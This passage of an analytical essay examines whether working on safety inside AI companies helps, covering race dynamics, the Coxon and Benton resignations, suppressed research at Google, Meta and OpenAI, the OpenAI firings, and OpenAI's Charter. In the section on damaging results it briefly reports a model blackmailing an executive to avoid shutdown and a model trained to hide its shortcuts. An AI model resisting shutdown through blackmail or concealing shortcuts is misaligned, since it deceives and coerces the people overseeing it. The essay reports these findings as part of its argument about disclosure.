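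All this can be true even if RLHF also sped up the race. Premise 3 depends on whether companies would have developed RLHF just as soon for profit. If so, the safety researchers who worked on it added little to either safety or the speed of the race. Alignment science is easier to defend because evidence that a training method fails rarely makes a product more attractive, though it may help a company fix one.

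### When only careful companies adopt the results

A profitable method like RLHF spreads without any law. A precaution that costs time or computing power may spread only among companies that already care, and some critics have built an argument against relying on safety research from this. It has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable models improve them faster, because they attract more investment and can use the models in their own research.
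2. Careful companies develop models more slowly, since they run more tests and lose time when a model fails one.
3. Careless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without rules that bind everyone, careful companies adopt new precautions and careless ones don't.

Suppose researchers show that developers need an extra month of testing. The careful companies add the month and fall behind. Investors then favour the careless ones, whose stronger models help them pull further ahead. On this argument, when regulation is weak, good safety research leads to a more reckless leading company than weak research would. Its proponents conclude that more money and effort should go into lobbying and policy work.

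The claim that caution slows a company down is the most doubtful of the four. Anthropic has kept releasing some of the strongest models in the industry while presenting itself as the careful developer. Caution may slow a company less than claimed. Or Anthropic may have been cautious only when that didn't threaten its competitive position, which is closer to what worries Zarkesh. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

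The argument gives reason to doubt that a careful developer can lead for long by example alone. It doesn't favour outside research over in-house research, because a careful company would adopt a useful precaution whether its own staff or a university discovered it, and a careless one could ignore it either way.

### An illustration of the trade-off

Invented numbers show what premise 3 requires. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% without a careful developer at the front, and that such a developer's research and influence cut it to 16%. But its presence also speeds up the race, which leaves everyone less time to prepare and multiplies the remaining risk. If the multiplier is 1.1, the risk is 17.6%, and the company has still reduced it. At 1.25 the risk is back at 20%, and above that the world would have been safer without the company.

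In general, if the company cuts the risk by a fraction *c*, it breaks even when the multiplier equals 1/(1 − *c*). This is about 1.11 for a cut of one tenth, 1.25 for one fifth, and 2 for one half. The formula does not depend on the original 20% risk, so people who put the chance of disaster at 2% should apply the same test to premise 3 as people who put it at 50%, as long as the resulting risk stays below 100%. Their estimates do matter for other questions, such as how much benefit from AI the world should give up to avoid the danger.

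By the same formula, a second careful company is harder to justify than the first. If rivals have already learned most of what a careful developer can teach them, a newcomer might cut the remaining risk by only a tenth while speeding up AI development as much as the first did.

Nobody has good estimates of either number. In the letter summarized in 杨 (2026), *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*, Zarkesh thinks Anthropic accelerated the race directly by pushing the frontier. Zarkesh also thinks competition with Anthropic may have led OpenAI and Google to concentrate more on AI that improves itself, and that Chinese developers may have gained through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Zarkesh doesn't estimate in the letter how many months any of this saved these companies.

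On the other side, Anthropic can point to its policy on publishing capability research and to the delayed release of the first Claude. In early December 2026, Amodei also announced measures to slow work on the company's next model. But keeping research private has only a limited effect once a company sells the resulting model. A successful product is a small case of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because competitors learn from it that something is possible.

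### The prestige that safety teams lend

Another argument against in-house work is that a good safety researcher can do harm by joining a company even when the research itself is sound. Its proponents assume that the company's leaders will keep enlarging their models whatever the safety staff find. On this view, the staff can't keep up with this growth and their role becomes nearly ceremonial, but their presence still makes the company look responsible. This helps the company resist strict rules and recruit idealistic engineers, some of whom then make the models more powerful.

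Defenders of such jobs answer that even a researcher without influence finds out what is going on. If the company does something reckless, an employee can become a whistleblower, while an outsider probably won't know about it. Researchers who build the models may also take the risks more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who worries about them. And a company's internal politics can change, and then it helps to have people there who have already thought about the problem.

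The strength of this answer depends largely on whether staff speak out, and how early. A researcher who always waits for clearer proof of danger helps the company's reputation for years and may never give the warning that was supposed to justify that help.

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* discusses these considerations alongside more practical ones. The reasons to join a company include access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, able colleagues, skills, status and a high salary. Results can also reach products quickly, because someone in the researcher's management is responsible for persuading the decision-makers. The essay suggests that making some companies more powerful might also be good for the world, though this can't be true of all of them at once.

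The essay warns people considering joining that new employees have little freedom to choose their own problems and may not be able to discuss their work in public. Employees' views tend to drift towards those of the people around them, and their shares give them a reason to want the company to succeed. Changing the company from inside is probably much harder than newcomers expect. Many safety-minded employees, some very senior, left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 after losing confidence that its leaders would give safety enough priority.

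The essay's point about replaceability separates the individual's decision from the company's. More people want these jobs than the companies can hire, so if an applicant declines, someone else will probably take the job. The essay leaves open how much worse that person would be. If the difference is small, joining does little harm or good. Judging whether Anthropic should exist means imagining the industry without it, which is a far bigger change than replacing one applicant with another.

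Thoughtful people who worry about AI have made opposite choices about whether to work at such companies. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes Joe Carlsmith's move from a grant-making organisation, where he had led research into the risks of advanced AI, to a job helping to design Claude's character.

### The resignations of Coxon and Benton

Coxon spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining gives a model much of its general ability, so his work was making models more capable. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. In his view, many people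 at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it and continued anyway. He thought that preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He considered the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure researchers were under, though Stanciuc notes that he did not call it fake.

Benton, who had worked on safety research, left at the end of August. Coxon's announcement led him to publish his reasons on 11 September, sooner than he had planned. He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. He did not single out Anthropic, but thought it was partly luck that the company had not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

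Benton was about to join METR. He doubted the public would support limits on AI while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening at the frontier, and he wanted to show that independent checks were possible. He called on companies to disclose more about the pace of their progress and to report accidents and near misses under stricter rules. He also wanted minimum standards for safety frameworks, with outside assessors verifying that companies met them.

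Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and had been Benton's manager, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps in the next few years. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. Shortly before, the company had said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

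Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere. He told Axios in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company just as publicly. Colleagues also agreed with him in their own names, so the warnings are difficult to dismiss as marketing, which is how sceptics have often explained such talk from AI companies.

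Sincere belief in the three premises doesn't show that they are true, though. Coxon could report that people at Anthropic believe someone else would build the technology anyway. Whether they are right depends on what governments and rival companies would agree to, and pretraining research gives no special insight into that.

Benton was better placed to say whether safety findings changed what Anthropic did. In his statement, he blames competition in general and gives no example of the company setting a result aside. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure would lead to later. Premise 3 concerns how the race would have gone without Anthropic, which no employee has seen.

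Counting departures wouldn't help much either, because people who leave over a principle have a reason to publish an explanation, and those who stay mostly have none. Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic, which might reflect confidence in the strategy, agreement among like-minded colleagues or the value of unvested shares. Coxon and Hubinger both thought the danger very serious but made opposite decisions. They seem to disagree about whether working at the company makes things better, and estimates of the danger can't resolve that.

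The resignations showed that former insiders can influence governments. Solender reports that within three days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Republican leaders in the House gave no sign of considering it pressing, and one senior Democrat on a committee thought Coxon was wrong. Coxon probably owed much of the attention to having worked at two leading developers. His case gives some support to the idea that working at the frontier of AI brings influence, although he gained most of his influence by leaving.

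Stanciuc reports that Hubinger replied that he thought Anthropic was doing what it could, but conceded that it had no plan so far for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and no clear prospect of one. This is the part of his reply most relevant to Anthropic's strategy. It doesn't prove the problem impossible, but Anthropic wrote in a 2023 essay that it should always act as though it might be in the worst case until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In the same essay, Anthropic took on the task of sounding the alarm if safety methods failed, but this admission came from an employee's personal account.

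## Whether company researchers can report findings that hurt the company

Hubinger made that admission under his own name while working at Anthropic. Researchers at other companies have lost their jobs in disputes over milder statements, and some say managers stopped them from publishing their findings, or even recording them.

Safety researchers at an AI company have a conflict of interest. The US Institute of Medicine defined the term in 2009 as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary one. For these researchers, the primary interest is finding out how dangerous a model is, and the secondary interests include a salary, shares and the goodwill of managers. A researcher can have a conflict of interest and still judge well, because the definition requires only a risk of undue influence.

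### Four freedoms

How independent a researcher is depends on four freedoms:

1. to choose the question
2. to see the data
3. to publish the answer
4. to keep one's job afterwards

Researchers often lack either access to a company's records or the freedom to choose their questions and publish what they find. Tenured professors can usually choose their questions, publish the answers and keep their jobs, but they seldom see a company's training records. A developer's staff can see the records but may have little say over what they study. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident saw many of OpenAI's records and wrote their own report, but they needed OpenAI's agreement on the questions. Since resigning, Coxon can speak more freely about Anthropic's models but can no longer examine the unreleased ones.

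A company can influence which questions its researchers study without forbidding any, because it controls staff and computing power. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI wound down several projects outside language models in a reorganisation, and that the teams behind its image and video generators had limited resources. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that OpenAI remained committed to long-term foundational research. These projects were not about safety, but a company could withhold resources from a safety project in the same way.

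The freedoms also affect each other, since a researcher who expects to lose their job over a paper may never propose the study. A blocked paper usually leaves a draft or an email that can become public later, but a study that nobody dared to propose leaves no record. The documented cases are therefore mostly about publication and dismissal, even if companies restrict the choice of question more often.

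### Google's review of sensitive topics

In 2020 Google added a step to its internal review of research papers, asking researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they worked on "sensitive topics". The review had previously checked mostly for problems such as leaked trade secrets. Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters revealed the new procedure that December. The topics included face analysis, sorting people by race or political affiliation, the oil industry, China, and systems that recommend content. YouTube depends on such a system, so the list covered part of Google's own business.

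Having to consult a lawyer mildly limits which questions researchers can study. Dave and Dastin also found at least three cases where Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. In one, a senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The draft had warned that these systems can spread disinformation and contribute to political polarisation. The published version said that they can promote accurate information and fairness, and it did not credit the Google researchers who worked on it.

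The best-known dispute concerned Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper Gebru wrote with colleagues and outside academics, discussed the risks of ever larger language models, including their energy use, the prejudices they absorb from their training text, and the ease with which their fluent answers mislead readers. In November 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. She asked who had objected and why, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google would not meet certain conditions. In early December Google ended her employment with immediate effect. Google said it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru said she had been fired.

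Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, replied that the authors had sent the paper for review a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks. He also objected that the paper ignored recent work on making large models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's team answered that Google had often approved papers at a day's notice. Dean's criticism of the content may have had some merit, but the authors could easily have added the missing references before the final version was due. Google's demand that they withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it makes more sense if the company was worried about being associated with the conclusions.

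The paper still appeared in March 2021, because its first author, the linguist Emily Bender, worked at the University of Washington, outside Google's control. Gebru had been free to choose the question, and she needed no secret data because the paper relied on published work. But she lacked permission to publish it as a Google employee, and she lost her job in the dispute. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts her departure had raised among staff, and the company promised to improve its review process. Google also dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. She had been searching her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru, and Google's stated grounds included taking confidential documents out of the company.

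### Deleted interviews at Meta

In September 2025, Jon Swaine and Naomi Nix reported in The Washington Post that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about the company's research on children who use its virtual reality headsets. In one case, a teenage boy told Meta researchers visiting his family in Germany that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten, through the headset. Two of the researchers said their boss ordered them to delete the recording and all written notes of the boy's remarks.

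The employees traced the restrictions to 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal research on Instagram's harm to some teenagers. Within weeks, they said, Meta tightened its rules for research on sensitive subjects such as children and harassment. The documents describe advice to involve lawyers in such studies, so that legal privilege would protect the communications, and to word findings vaguely, without terms such as "illegal".

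Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also pointed out that privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

The privacy argument could justify deleting a recording, depending on what the mother had agreed to, but it doesn't explain why researchers should avoid the word "illegal". The 180 approved studies are evidence that Meta's staff could study safety. The employees complained about what happened to the findings, and the number of approved studies is weak evidence about that.

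This case also affects the argument from access, which assumes that staff have better evidence than outsiders. If a company has its researchers delete an interview, neither its staff nor an auditor can return to it later.

### OpenAI's economic research

Former OpenAI staff have complained mostly about the difficulty of publishing research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He also thought that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, said he left in autumn 2024 partly because it was hard to publish on everything he thought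 important, though he considered some limits on what employees publish reasonable.

*OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, a December 2025 WIRED report, cited four people familiar with the matter. They said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, such as job losses, and preferred to publish favourable findings. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company in September, wrote in a parting message that the economic research team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's de facto advocacy arm.

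After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI was putting AI into the world, it should also build solutions to the problems it studied. A spokesman said that the economists did rigorous work and also looked at where AI might cause disruption.

OpenAI had published uncomfortable economic research before. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which OpenAI staff wrote with a University of Pennsylvania economist, estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the work tasks of about 80% of American workers. A change of policy after 2023 is therefore more plausible than a ban that had always been in place. But none of the people WIRED spoke to produced a finished study that OpenAI had refused to release, so nobody outside the company can judge whether a manager suppressed sound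 research or rejected weak work.

Kwon's position is reasonable for a company, but if staff must have a solution ready before they publish a problem, the problems without solutions will be published last. In AI safety, those are likely to be the most serious.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni also took part. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), the three had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders look at them.

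Korbak, Wang and Balesni each gave a short account of their firing online. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

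They gave more detail in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Wang says she had permission to use the executive's account for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on a shared commitment to keep models monitorable, meaning people can still follow their reasoning. The letter says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives as he did it, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

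The three also deny leaking to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about supposedly less monitorable designs at OpenAI. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs.

Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to place outside safety auditors in the company. They also ask it not to go ahead with developments that make models harder to monitor. Finally, they ask it to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

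OpenAI rejects their account. In a statement of 9 October, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not describe them or link the dismissals to METR.

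OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found auto-deleting Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) says the company suspected them of passing model designs to an outside expert. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites an earlier Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Model designs and infrastructure are different things, so it is unclear what the researchers allegedly leaked.

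The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside. Both this and OpenAI's statement could be true, because an employee can break a rule on handling information without passing on a secret. The disappearing messages don't settle whether the researchers leaked anything, since many people use them because they worry about hackers, not only because they have something to hide. Once the messages are gone, neither side can easily prove what they contained. OpenAI also had recent grounds to worry about spying. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

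The two sides disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear. Korbak and colleagues say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that the company was writing its internal policies as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. OpenAI could do much to resolve this by publishing the rules in force that summer, with dates. It has not said publicly which rule each person broke, what information was involved or who received it. The letter also mentions rumours about a shared board-level memo, but the three say nobody at OpenAI raised this with them.

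Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked for some of this information in a letter on 29 October. Constantin reports that they wanted answers by 13 November about what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal. The members also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 over alleged leaks, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said that he had sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, and that OpenAI then looked for a pretext to fire him and cited a document with no secret information in it. Mowshowitz summarised this account in *OpenAI #8*, but warned that it was only one side and noted that OpenAI had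 not replied after more than a week.

Two such episodes are weak evidence of retaliation. A company that punishes critics would probably accuse them of leaking, since the charge sounds serious and the company can refuse to give details, but a company with real leaks would make the same accusation. Safety researchers who work with outsiders also have more chances than most employees to break the rules by mistake.

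The dismissals can discourage other employees whatever the reason for them. Someone at OpenAI who wants to discuss a worrying result with METR now knows that three colleagues with similar duties lost their jobs, but not why. OpenAI may have good legal reasons to keep personnel matters private, but it could still publish precise rules for contact with outsiders, as the letter asks, without discussing anyone's case. No one has shown that OpenAI fired the three to hide a particular finding, and the outside report on the Hugging Face incident had already come out in August.

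### Sponsorship and results in medicine

Individual disputes can't show how often a conflict of interest changes results. Medicine has better evidence on this, because companies and public bodies often pay for studies of similar treatments. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, covers 75 papers that each compared drug or device studies by who paid for them. Where the papers reported similar measures, the reviewers pooled the results into a risk ratio, which is above 1 when the outcome was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

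| Outcome | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favourable on whether the treatment works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Results favourable on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 60 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 76 of every 100 industry-funded ones did. Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. Industry studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping participants and staff from knowing who gets which treatment. A company can follow every rule and still get a favorable result by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or choosing an outcome the drug does well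 on. It may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs it already expects to work, in which case part of the gap isn't bias.

The result on harms is the most relevant to AI safety, but it is also the least certain. Its interval runs from well below 1 to nearly 3, so the data are consistent with a large bias in either direction or none. Tobacco research is a closer comparison for research on whether a product is dangerous. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The articles reviewed much the same published evidence, so the difference came largely from how their authors selected and interpreted it. The industry may also have sought out scientists who already doubted the harm.

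These numbers are a poor guide to the size of any bias in AI research. Lundh and colleagues could compare industry studies with independent ones on similar questions, but there is often no independent study of an unreleased AI model. AI developers also have more room to change a test along the way than drug researchers, who follow written protocols, and this might make the bias worse. In-house researchers depend more on their company than the university doctors who run many industry-funded trials depend on the sponsor.

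But AI companies may sometimes benefit from alarming results. A drug company gains nothing by announcing that its pill is dangerous, whereas an AI company that reports a model's skill at hacking also advertises the model's ability. It gains a reputation for candour too, which may help it work with governments and recruit staff. Companies probably still have a reason to withhold findings that embarrass a product without making it look powerful, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice.

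### Which topics company researchers study

The figures of Strauss and colleagues partly fit this pattern. They drew their safety papers from 9,439 papers on generative AI by the same companies and universities. Companies gave less attention to problems in released products, such as biased answers, as they turned towards work done before release. Strauss and colleagues also found little research on addictive features and copyright, both of which could expose a developer to lawsuits.

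Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams used a narrower sample in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). They sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches to safety, and asked how much reason a company had to pursue each. They did not expect the companies' incentives to improve much in three neglected areas: the dangers of many AI systems interacting, designs that are safe from the outset, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem.

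The forecast about model organisms was wrong. Anthropic has since published several model organism studies, including its 2025 work on reward hacking. Commercial incentives evidently don't determine what a company's researchers study, at least when its leaders and staff care about the question.

Both studies count topics, so they don't measure bias in the way that Lundh and colleagues do. A company might avoid a topic because it fears the answer, because its staff find other problems more interesting or because a university is already working on it. To detect bias in results, someone would have to compare company and independent answers to the same question about the same model. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 came close, but the testers were competitors with interests of their own.

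### Damaging results that companies published

Companies do publish findings that make them look bad. Google disclosed that it had accidentally trained a model to hide its shortcuts. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 participants, in which people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. OpenAI could easily have withheld this result. It doesn't prove that ChatGPT made people lonely, because the participants chose how much to use it.

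In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations each week showing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96% of runs of an invented scenario in which the executive planned to shut it down.

These examples show that company researchers can sometimes report bad news, but each company also had something to offset the damage. Two months after the parents of a teenager who had died sued it, OpenAI published the suicide figures along with evidence that a newer model handled such conversations better. Anthropic's study did not single out Claude. It tested 16 models from several developers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. These circumstances don't make the results less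 informative, but they do suggest that a damaging finding is easier to publish when the company has a remedy to announce or when its rivals have the same problem.

Published results also can't show how much a company held back. Suppose one developer makes 20 damaging discoveries and publishes them all, while another makes 40 and publishes 20. Outsiders who count damaging papers, as defenders of the companies sometimes do, will see 20 from each and may think the two developers equally open.

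Medicine has partly solved this problem because regulators keep their own records. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with what journals had published. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were unpublished and 11 had been published in a way that made them look positive. Someone who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, when about half had.

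No public body keeps a comparable list of the safety studies that AI companies begin, so withheld work usually comes to light through leaks and lawsuits. In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings alleging that Meta abandoned a 2020 study after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Constantin describes the letter in which House Democrats wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The Democrats cited The New York Times for the warnings and complained that OpenAI had left them out of its reply to an earlier inquiry.

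AI companies could register safety studies with an outside body before they know the results, as medical journals have required for clinical trials since 2005. The entry could stay confidential if the topic was hazardous. An auditor could then count how many registered studies never led to a report and ask why. A register would have recorded Meta's Facebook study, but it would not help a researcher at Google who chose a different topic after hearing from the legal team that the first was sensitive.

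## What founding statements and charters promise, and what makes a promise binding

When Korbak and colleagues protested their dismissal, they asked OpenAI to keep a promise Altman had publicly made a few weeks earlier. Researchers who want a company to act on a dangerous finding often have little to appeal to besides its promises. AI companies made some of their most far-reaching promises in founding statements and charters, in several cases years before they had models that could do much harm. The value of those promises depends on their wording and on who can enforce them.

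### Five questions to ask of a promise

1. Is the condition observable? An outsider should be able to tell when the promise applies.
2. Is the action specific? An outsider should be able to tell whether the company has done it.
3. Who judges whether the condition holds and whether the company has acted?
4. What happens on breach?
5. Who can change the text?

A mortgage sets a payment date and the sum owed. A court settles disputes, the lender can take the house if the borrower doesn't pay, and neither side can change the contract alone. A company's statement that it will benefit humanity has almost none of these features.

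This test measures only how hard it is for a company to abandon a promise once keeping it goes against the company's interests. A promise can do well on the test and still be worth little, since a company could bind itself tightly to something trivial. Vague wording was also defensible in 2015, because nobody knew what dangerous AI would look like and a precise rule might have targeted the wrong thing. Even a vague promise can have some force without a court, since staff who joined because of it may leave if the company drops it.

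### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014. Press reports at the time said that DeepMind's founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Neither company published the terms. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, under which the board would control DeepMind's core technology if DeepMind created AGI.

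On paper, DeepMind's agreement with Google to set up a board was one of the strongest promises in the field, because it was part of a contract and gave power to someone other than Google's management. But Google never announced who sat on the board, so outsiders could not ask the members whether they met or what they decided. DeepMind's leaders apparently didn't think the board was enough protection, because they spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. DeepMind's founders could perhaps have sued over a breach, but the public, whom the board was supposed to protect, could not read the agreement.

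### OpenAI's founding post

OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. In the founding post, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would try to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Altman went further in an interview at the launch, saying anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

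The founders qualified this within weeks. Brockman wrote in January 2016 that only the mission was fixed and that everything else, including openness, was a tactic. He added that OpenAI would disclose any change of approach unless disclosure seemed unsafe. Sutskever told colleagues in a private email the same month that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI. He favoured sharing everything for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI released the email in 2024, during a dispute with its co-founder Elon Musk.

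Anyone who read Brockman's answer had fair warning. But someone who joined OpenAI because of Altman's version had no promise to hold the company to, since a company can encourage people to publish and still publish very little.

### The Charter of 2018

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. The text has not changed since at least March 2019, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

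OpenAI's Charter commits the company to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other developers to adopt that research. The Charter sets no budget or deadline for this work, so OpenAI could cut most of its safety research and still argue that it was keeping the commitment.

OpenAI's Charter says the company expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published, and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This is mostly a forecast, but it limits the acceptable reasons for secrecy. In March 2023 OpenAI withheld the size, training data and training method of its model GPT-4, citing both safety and "the competitive landscape", which the Charter doesn't list as a reason to publish less. Kokotajlo and Brundage later complained that it was hard to publish at OpenAI, although they worked on risk and policy, which were among the subjects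 on which the company had expected to share more. Nobody had the standing to make OpenAI explain either departure from the Charter.

### The promise to assist a rival

The Charter's most unusual clause comes from a worry that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Three things have to be true before the clause applies:

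1. Another project is close to building AGI.
2. It is likely to get there before OpenAI.
3. It shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously.

OpenAI planned to work out the specifics case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger. Because this is only an example, OpenAI can set a different trigger for any particular rival.

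The trigger is also ambiguous, because "success" could mean building AGI at all or building it first. Suppose OpenAI and two rivals each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. If success means building it at all, both rivals qualify, and OpenAI would have to choose which one to help even though its own chances are just as good. If success means building it first, three evenly matched companies can each have at most a one-in-three chance, so none qualifies, however close AGI is. The clause works best when one rival has a clear lead and is hardest to apply in a close race, which is the situation OpenAI said it feared.

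The Charter doesn't say who decides. Presumably OpenAI's directors would, and they would have to declare that a competitor was ahead and trustworthy, then give up much of the company's business. Nobody can observe a rival's chance of success, and the best evidence about it lies in the rival's unreleased models. The rival would also have to agree to be helped, and competition authorities might object.

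OpenAI has agreed to outside verification when money was at stake, but it has never named anyone to judge whether its promise to assist a rival applies. Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI used to depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and from October 2025 an independent panel of experts would have had to verify any declaration that it had. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, and Willison concluded that the AGI provision was dead.

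daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarises a blogger's 2026 argument that OpenAI had already met the condition in its charter for when it should stop competing. The blogger reasoned that a rival was likely to reach AGI first, because Altman's forecasts for AGI had shortened to about two years and OpenAI's best models ranked behind those of Anthropic and Google on public leaderboards.

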